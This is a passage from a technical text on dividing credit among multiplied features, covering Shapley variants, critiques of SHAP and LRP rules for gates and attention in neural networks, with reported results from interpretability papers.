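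More than one index satisfies the usual axioms when they are extended to pairs. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies them and also minimises a weighted squared error of this kind. They criticise Shapley-Taylor because the effect it gives a single feature depends only on what that feature does alone. In their example, 11 people share a task that needs at least two people. Each person adds 1 to the result, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.2. The result is 0 for all 11 together and 0 for anyone alone, so Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which are much closer to the 1 and −0.2 that define the task.

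For spending, though, a feature's effect on its own has a plain meaning. Price accounts for 44 if nothing else changes, and a procurement manager can check that figure against an invoice. Shapley-Taylor is easier to explain when a formula has a meaningful baseline, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting the outputs of other combinations.

### Grouping features that interact

The opposite remedy is to report fewer numbers. Sivill and Flach's Shapley sets give one share to each group of interacting features. Features in different groups do not interact, so no joint part has to be split.

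If the formula is unknown, the program must find the groups itself. It first tests whether one feature interacts with any of the others, by checking whether changing that feature and all the others at once has the same effect as changing the feature alone plus changing the others alone. If the effects match, that one test rules out every interaction with the feature. If not, the program splits the others in half and repeats the test on each half. Sivill and Flach give a running time that grows with n log n for n features, much less than testing every possible group would take. The user must set a threshold for what counts as an interaction, and if the model was fitted to noisy data, a low threshold could merge nearly all the features into one group.

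Groups can also be built into the model itself. You et al. convert an existing network into one that makes a separate prediction from each of up to 20 groups of features and adds the weighted predictions together. Their results also show how much a list of the most important single features leaves out. On an image data set, the original network misclassified 9.7% of images when it saw them whole, and 32.7% when it saw only the 20% of each image that LIME ranked highest.

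Features can be grouped for a bill from two suppliers: one could report each supplier's total and then the Shapley shares of that total. Grouping doesn't help when the whole output is a single product of features.

### A warning for each share

A share near zero is sometimes the average of large effects in opposite directions. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an admissions rule admits applicants whose score, $g + d - 2gd$, is above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for the first department and −1 for the second. A woman who applies to the first department scores 0 and is rejected. If both features average zero, her Shapley values for gender and department are both 0, yet a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted.

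For the woman, each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second. A *Shapley residual* detects such variation. The method looks for a game in which the feature keeps its actual marginal contributions and the others contribute nothing. Such a game exists only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Otherwise, least squares finds the closest game, which assigns the feature its Shapley value, and the residual is the remaining mismatch. Dividing the residual's length by the length of the vector of the feature's marginal contributions gives a number from 0 to just under 1.

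For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with means of zero, the scaled residuals are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for each of the others. For the purchase, they are 0.47 for the amount, 0.16 for the price and 0.46 for the exchange rate. Most of the price's share therefore comes from the price alone, while the shares of the other two depend heavily on how the price changed.

The same paper applies residuals to a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The tree's average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. Knowing that the light level is 320 raises it to 0.40, but if the hour is already known to be 10, learning the light level lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01. The light's Shapley value is −0.04, the average of +0.16 and −0.24. Someone who saw only the −0.04 would think the light hardly mattered.

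Computing residuals requires the output of every coalition, which limits them to about 20 to 30 features, and the paper acknowledges that people may find them hard to interpret. A simpler warning is the range of each feature's marginal contributions:

| | Shapley value | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8.58 | 1 | 18 |
| Price | 62.33 | 44 | 82.5 |
| Exchange rate | 15.08 | 2 | 30 |

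When all the factors are positive and rise from the baseline, as here, a feature's contribution is lowest when the other features are at their baseline values and highest when they are at their actual values. Finding both takes two model runs per feature, plus one run at the baseline and one at the actual values. In other models, the extremes may occur at an intermediate coalition.

### Credit for features that could not matter

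Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to decide which features matter. They look for sets of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of these sets. They found classifiers for which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero.

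Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example that is also a sum of products. The model has two features that are each 0 or 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (1 - x_1)\bigl(2x_2 - \tfrac12\bigr).$$

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it stays 1 whatever $x_2$ is, because $x_1 = 1$ removes the second term. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. The value for $x_2$ comes from the rise from 0.75 to 1.25 when $x_2$ is learned first.

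The arithmetic correctly divides the difference from the average, as it did for the loan applicant whose income received credit for a refusal. But people who read the 0 as "this feature doesn't matter" would be badly wrong. Choosing a single baseline doesn't necessarily help either. With a baseline of (0, 0), the shares are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

The critics' later papers narrow the objection. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attribute these failures only to how SHAP defines a coalition's worth, and keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues make a coalition worth 1 if its values guarantee the prediction, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. In the example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Likewise, for an applicant with enough income and a past default, this definition would assign the whole refusal to the default.

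But for a product of numbers, this remedy gives the equal split again. If the firm's amounts, prices and exchange rates can all vary widely, we can guarantee spending close to 90 only by fixing all three at their actual values. The purchase would therefore get 1/3 for each feature, and so would (0.1, 2, 5). The corrected scores are useful when some features can make others irrelevant, as in logical rules, but they cannot show that the price rose more than the amount.

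### Importance across a data set

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, raise different objections. They study how important a feature is for predictions in general, and they measure a coalition's worth by how well a model predicts from the coalition's features alone. Most such models are poor, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a feature's performance in them should matter. They also see no reason why importances should add up when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

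They prefer a slightly modified version of LOCO, short for Leave Out Covariates, which measures how much the squared prediction error increases without a feature. This has a clear meaning, but it counts each joint part once for every feature involved. For example, a product of three independent factors, each with a coefficient of variation of 1, has a variance of 7 in units of the squared mean. Each factor accounts for 1 on its own, but dropping it increases the squared error by 4, so the three increases add up to 12. The Shapley values are 7/3 each and add up to 7.

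These are again a pure effect, a full effect and a Shapley value, this time applied to variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman don't require the values to add up to a particular total, so the total of 12 would not be a problem for them. Someone deciding which measurement to stop collecting should use LOCO, because that person will drop one feature and keep the rest. But LOCO is zero for a feature that another feature duplicates, so if two features both have a LOCO of zero, it may not be safe to drop both.

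### Predicting what happens near the input

Many people use shares to predict how a model responds to a change in its input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, these predictions can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers Shapley values, integrated gradients and every other method that meets two conditions: it satisfies completeness, and when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the share it would get from its own function alone.

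An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why. Let the score be $2 - (x-1)^2$, where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 has a score of 2. There is only one feature, so by completeness its share must be 2. The score is at its maximum at x = 1, so raising x further would lower it, but the person might conclude from the share that raising x would raise the score. Any other curve with the same average and the same height at x = 1 would also give a share of 2, whether it was rising, falling or flat there.

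The theorem extends this to many features. For any share and any behaviour near the input, a flexible enough class of models contains a model with both. A test based on the share therefore cannot reliably distinguish a model whose output rises near the input from one whose output falls there. The proof assumes that the baseline extends outside this neighbourhood and that the models' outputs can vary freely between the neighbourhood and the baseline.

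The theorem doesn't apply to the spending formula, because a known product has a fixed shape. When all the factors are positive, raising any of them always raises spending. Even so, the amount's share of 8.58 doesn't show that one more unit would cost 18. In (−0.1, −2, 5), the two negative features have positive shares, although raising either one lowers the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, to see whether the methods do better on real models than in the theorem's worst case. For each data set they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its share predicted the direction or size of the model's response. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Derivatives and LIME did better on simple tables of numbers, but on images every method was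 comparable to guessing.

They recommend running the model repeatedly with the change in question. This is easy with a formula, so there is no reason to infer the effect of a price cut from price's share of the output. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are collinear, equally good trained models unavoidably rank them differently. Its remedy is to combine the attributions of many models.

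### Tests on people and on known functions

There is less evidence on whether shares help the people who read them. Kumar and colleagues describe a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another experiment, SHAP explanations did not measurably help people judge whether a prediction was correct. Neither study was specifically about products. Misunderstanding seems more likely for products because each feature's share depends on the other features' values.

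Comparisons between methods are also less conclusive than they look. Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from their corrected scores on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that gives the most weight to the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers. The ranking can therefore depend heavily on how a coalition's worth is defined, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking is better, because it uses their own corrected scores as the reference.

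Even when the model is a known product and every quantity can be computed, a benchmark needs a definition of the correct answer. For the purchase, that definition determines which method scores best. The derivative scores best if the test is the cost of one more unit, and the Shapley values score best if it is the total increase. If the test is the squared error over all eight combinations of old and new values, LIME with a very wide kernel scores best.

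## Dividing products inside neural networks

In a language model, many multiplications have two factors that both depend on the input text. One could find out which words led to the model's next word by treating each word as a feature and computing Shapley values, but a prompt of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ coalitions. A method that needs much less computation starts at the output and passes credit backwards through the network, one operation at a time. This method needs a rule for dividing credit between the two factors of each multiplication.

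### Where networks multiply

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In an *attention* layer, each token collects information from other tokens. The network computes a query vector $q$ for the token that is collecting, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for every token $i$ that it can collect from. The result is

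$$\text{output} = \sum_i A_i\,v_i, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \frac{q \cdot k_2}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score for that token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_i$ that add up to 1, and the network then multiplies the weights by the values.

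A *gate* is a number that the network computes from the input and multiplies by another signal to control how much of that signal passes through. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, use gates between 0 and 1 to control how much they keep in memory. Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, multiplies the main output of each block by a gate. Many transformers, including the Llama models, also have gates in the layers that process each token separately. Normalisation layers contain a less obvious product, because they multiply a vector by one over its standard deviation.

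In the spending formula, each factor belonged to one feature. Here the same word can affect both the gate and the signal, so the fast exact methods for products don't apply to the whole network. The rules below divide credit only at a single multiplication.

### Four rules for one gate

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method for passing credit backwards. It usually starts with the *logit*, the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability. When a neuron's output is a sum, LRP divides the neuron's credit in proportion to the terms. If one input adds 6 and another subtracts 2, the output is 4, and a credit of 8 is divided into 12 for the first input and −4 for the second. If every operation passes on exactly the credit it receives, the credits of the input tokens add up to the logit. This is completeness,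 which the LRP literature calls conservation. In practice, a little of the credit goes to the constant terms in the network.

A product has no terms to divide in proportion to. Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, and the output of 2 has a credit of 2:

| Rule | Gate (0.5) | Signal (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half each | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signal takes all | 0 | 2 | 2 |
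| In proportion to magnitude | 0.22 | 1.78 | 2 |

Gradient × input credits each factor with the whole output, as it does for any plain product. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) shows that this doubles the credit at Mamba's gates, because the gate and the signal it multiplies both come from the block's input, which is therefore credited twice. Each successive gate doubles the credit again, so after ten gates it is 1,024 times too large. Rescaling the total would not fix this, because networks also have connections that bypass the gates, and credit passing through those is not doubled.

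The half rule is the Shapley split with a baseline of zero. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, the two-factor formula gives the gate 0.5 × (0 + 4)/2 = 1 and the signal 4 × (0 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, prove more generally that each of N factors gets 1/N of the credit. The equal-split objection applies here too, since a gate of 4 and a signal of 0.5 would get the same shares.

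Zero is a meaningful baseline for a gate, because a closed gate lets nothing through. But one could also treat an open gate as normal. With a baseline of 1 for the gate and 0 for the signal, the Shapley values are −1 for the gate, because it blocked half the signal, and 3 for the signal.

The rule that the signal takes all the credit treats the gate as a constant. The product becomes the linear function 0.5 × signal, and its derivative times the signal is 2. This is a linear approximation with the gate held at its actual value. It is also the Shapley split if the gate's baseline equals its actual value, because the gate then has no change to get credit for. The rule therefore explains where the 2 came from, given that the gate was half open, but it can't explain why the gate was half open.

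Sharing by magnitude depends on the units in which the signal is measured. If the signal were ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large, the network would compute the same outputs, but the gate's share would fall from 0.22 to 0.02. The shares under the other three rules would not change.

### Detaching a factor from the gradient

The first three rules can be implemented with ordinary software for training networks. This software computes derivatives automatically and lets the user *detach* a number, which keeps its value but makes the software treat it as a constant. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) used this to turn gradient × input into a version of LRP by detaching the right numbers and then running gradient × input as usual.

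Write $g$ for the gate, $s$ for the signal and $y = gs$ for the output, and put detached quantities in square brackets. Let $D$ be the derivative of the logit with respect to $y$, so that the output's credit is $R = D\,y$. To give the signal everything, replace the product by

$$y = [g]\,s.$$

The derivative of $y$ with respect to $s$ is $g$, so the signal's credit is $D \cdot g \cdot s = R$. The derivative with respect to $g$ is zero, and so is the gate's credit. For the half rule, detach half of the product instead:

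$$y = \tfrac12\,gs + \bigl[\tfrac12\,gs\bigr].$$

The output is still 2. The derivative with respect to the gate is now $s/2 = 2$, and multiplying it by the gate's value of 0.5 gives 1. The derivative with respect to the signal is $g/2 = 0.25$, and multiplying that by 4 also gives 1.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that detaching works for all the LRP rules that transformers need. Detaching ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox with each rule programmed explicitly.

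Normalisation layers need the same treatment for the opposite reason. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised vector stays almost the same, and gradient × input assigns almost no credit in total. Ali and colleagues show that the proportion of credit that remains is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{variance})$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, nearly all the credit disappears, and detaching the standard deviation restores it.

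### What happens at the softmax

In attention, the two rules lead to different methods. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights, so all the credit goes to the values, a method called *frozen attention*. In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues give half the credit to the weights and pass that half back through the softmax to the scores, then to the queries and keys.

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use plain gradient × input, which loses some credit. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a credit of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second gets 0, and 0.76 is left over. They argue that this loss is justified because the softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of each weight isn't due to the scores. Forcing the leftover credit onto the scores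 also caused numerical problems. In one example, credits that should have been between −4 and 4 reached $10^{15}$.

The half rule's results also depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The rule assigns 2, 3 and 4 shares of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. With a zero baseline, the Shapley values of the whole product are 8 each. So applying a Shapley split at every multiplication doesn't always give the Shapley values of the whole network.

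To see whether this matters beyond arithmetic, You et al. built two attention networks without a softmax. They had identical weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. On images of handwritten digits, the two networks' AttnLRP credits had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical credits because the method depends only on the function being computed. The same test is impossible with standard attention, because the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order.

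### Tests of the rules

Without a known correct division, most researchers judge credits by changing the input. Ali and colleagues started with a text made entirely of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens in order of credit, highest first. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class. The table gives the average probability over the course of this process for two sets of film reviews:

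| Detached quantities | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| none (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| standard deviations in normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation layers. Freezing attention alone helped a little on SST-2 and slightly hurt on IMDB.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested gates directly. They removed tokens or image regions, once from most to least credit and once from least to most, and measured how far apart the two curves of the model's output were. A larger gap means a better ranking:

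| Treatment of Mamba's gates | Mamba-130M, SST-2 | Vim-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Gradient × input, with the doubling | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Signal takes all | 1.577 | 3.592 |

The half rule did best on both text and images. Giving everything to the signal did worse than leaving the doubling in place, even though it preserves the total and gradient × input does not. Completeness alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of the half rule. A ranking test also can't detect an error that multiplies all the credits by the same number. (Inside Mamba's memory component, the method does hold the input-dependent parameters fixed. Omitting that step reduced the two scores to 0.577 and 0.144, a much larger loss than any choice of gate rule caused.)

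The results for attention are mixed. The table compares AttnLRP with frozen attention. "Removal" is the same kind of test used for Mamba, and "answer found" is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the token with the most credit was part of the answer. "Single deletions" is the correlation between a token's credit and the change in output when only that token is removed.

| Source | Model and data | Measure | AttnLRP | Frozen attention |
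|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | removal | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | removal | 10.93 | 7.85 |
| | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD | answer found | 96% | 50% |
| | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD | answer found | 94% | 91% |
| You and colleagues | BERT, SST | removal | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | BERT, IMDB | removal | 6.36 | 6.75 |
| | BERT, SST | single deletions | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| | BERT, IMDB | single deletions | 0.25 | 0.26 |

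Mixtral shows by far the largest difference. Achtibat and colleagues point out that it has extra products outside attention, in its gated layers and in the layers that choose which parts of the network to use. Flan-T5-XL has only standard attention layers, and the two methods nearly tie on it. The 46-point gap therefore probably doesn't measure how much freezing attention worsens the results.

You et al. conclude from the single deletions that passing credit through the softmax is a major source of error, mostly in the middle and later layers. That conclusion depends on accepting single deletions as the standard. Single deletions measure full effects, so two words that duplicate each other can both look unimportant. When You et al. ranked tokens by the single deletions, the removal scores were 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB, below both methods. Because the reference itself ranked last, the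 test seems a weak basis for preferring frozen attention, though it does show that the two measures reward different things.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues ran a test that doesn't change the input. They used about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Here the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" because the subject is "keys". They divided the difference between the two logits among the tokens and checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. They counted only sentences that the model got right.

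| Model | AttnLRP | LRP with frozen attention | ALTI-Logit | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78% | 69% | | 29% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 64% | 56% | | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 71% | 74% | 87% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78% | 82% | 89% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 69% | 69% | 37% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89% | 75% | 61% | 38% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit also freezes attention, but it stops tracing credit when it reaches the layers that process each token separately. It performed best on GPT-2 but worse than AttnLRP on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between model families. Gates can't fully explain it, because AttnLRP also beat frozen attention on BERT, which has no gates.

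On GPT-2, gradient × input stayed close to chance, slightly below it for the small model and slightly above it for the XL model, so correcting the products and the normalisation clearly matters. It is less clear which of the two corrections is better. Even the better method for each model put at most about 41% of the positive credit on the subject. Some of the rest may be correct, because the grammar of a sentence doesn't determine which words the model used.

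Llama-3.2 dates from 2024, and the larger of the two versions has 3 billion parameters. The ranking of the two rules already differs between GPT-2 and Llama, so it would be risky to assume that either is better for the much larger models of 2026. Anyone who needs credits for a particular model should run both rules, which differ by only a few detached terms, and compare them on a task where the relevant words are known.

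### What frozen attention hides

Frozen attention also became part of a more ambitious method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, which explains a model's output with an *attribution graph*. The graph traces the computation through intermediate steps instead of crediting only the input tokens. The method first replaces the layers that process each token separately with an approximation made of more interpretable units. Researchers call these units features, but they are patterns inside the network rather than inputs. One such pattern is active on names of aunts and uncles. The graph has a node for each active pattern and an edge for the credit that one pattern receives from another.

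Freezing the attention weights makes the edges easy to compute, because attention then only takes a weighted sum of values, which leaves no joint contributions to divide among features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses the same property. The graph it builds for a given input is strictly linear without approximating any nonlinear function, and analysing it takes only one forward and one backward pass.

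The drawback is that the graph takes the attention weights as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally in one sentence and breaks off after "Aunt" in the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name. It doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to another word, which is most of what one would want to know. Kamath and colleagues write that this omission makes the graph useless for many prompts.

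The signal was assigned all the credit for its product with the gate. If one word determines the gate and another supplies the signal, the first word gets no credit through this product, even if changing it would change the answer.

### Listing the products of queries and keys

Kamath and colleagues recover the missing part from the scores. Each token's vector is approximately a sum of patterns, so we can multiply out the product of query and key. Let $a_i$ be the strength of pattern $i$ at the token that is collecting, $b_j$ the strength of pattern $j$ at the token it collects from, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ the patterns' directions. Apart from a constant scale, the score is

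$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\bigl(u_i^{\top} W u_j\bigr) + \text{remaining terms},$$

where the matrix $W$ combines the network's query and key weights. The remaining terms come from constants and from the part of each vector that the patterns don't explain. Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of patterns, and the method reports the pairs without splitting them. In Jansma's terms, this is a decomposition rather than an attribution.

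A variant of the prompt shows why the pairs are worth keeping. The aunt is now called Mary Sue, the text ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs contribute strongly to the score: "Mary" with "token after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" with the same pattern on the other side. The mixed pairs contribute little. Suppose each matching pair adds 4 and each mixed pair adds 0. The half rule gives each of the four patterns 2. It would give the same result if all four pairs added 2, although each pattern on one side would then match both patterns on the other equally.

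The scores explain one attention weight at a time, so we also need to know which weights matter. A layer contains many *attention heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. For every edge of the graph, Kamath and colleagues compute each head's share of the credit. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two patterns, so they place patterns at every layer. Each edge then passes through only one head at a time. However, the credit that passes through the other layers is no longer linear, and may hold only for the particular prompt.

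They checked several explanations by changing patterns and rerunning the model. In the Aunt Sally prompt, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" pattern on "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention weights of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. Other heads probably compensate for the loss when their attention isn't frozen, and a graph with frozen attention can't show this.

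In one example, the model answers yes or no to whether a banana is yellow and, in a second prompt, whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both prompts, the graph has strong edges from fairly general patterns on "banana", which do little to explain why the answers differ. The difference is in the product of the colour's query and the banana's key. Strengthening a "red" pattern and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side changed the answer from yes to no.

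These interventions are better evidence than a high score on a ranking test, because they measure the effect of changing the proposed cause. But they cover only a handful of prompts on one model, and some of the explanations are incomplete. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to a "correct answer" pattern on the option "1945". Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model identified that answer as correct, because the parts of the computation that the patterns don't explain obscured the inputs from other tokens.

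Explaining a score doesn't fully explain an attention weight either, because the softmax computes each token's weight from the scores of all the tokens. If a token has a score of 5 and the only other token also has 5, its weight is 0.5. If the other token has a score of 1, the weight is 0.98. The same pairs produce the 5 in both cases, so explaining the higher weight also requires explaining why the other token's score was low. The method computes the other tokens' scores too, but Kamath and colleagues still had to search by hand for the pairs that had suppressed them.
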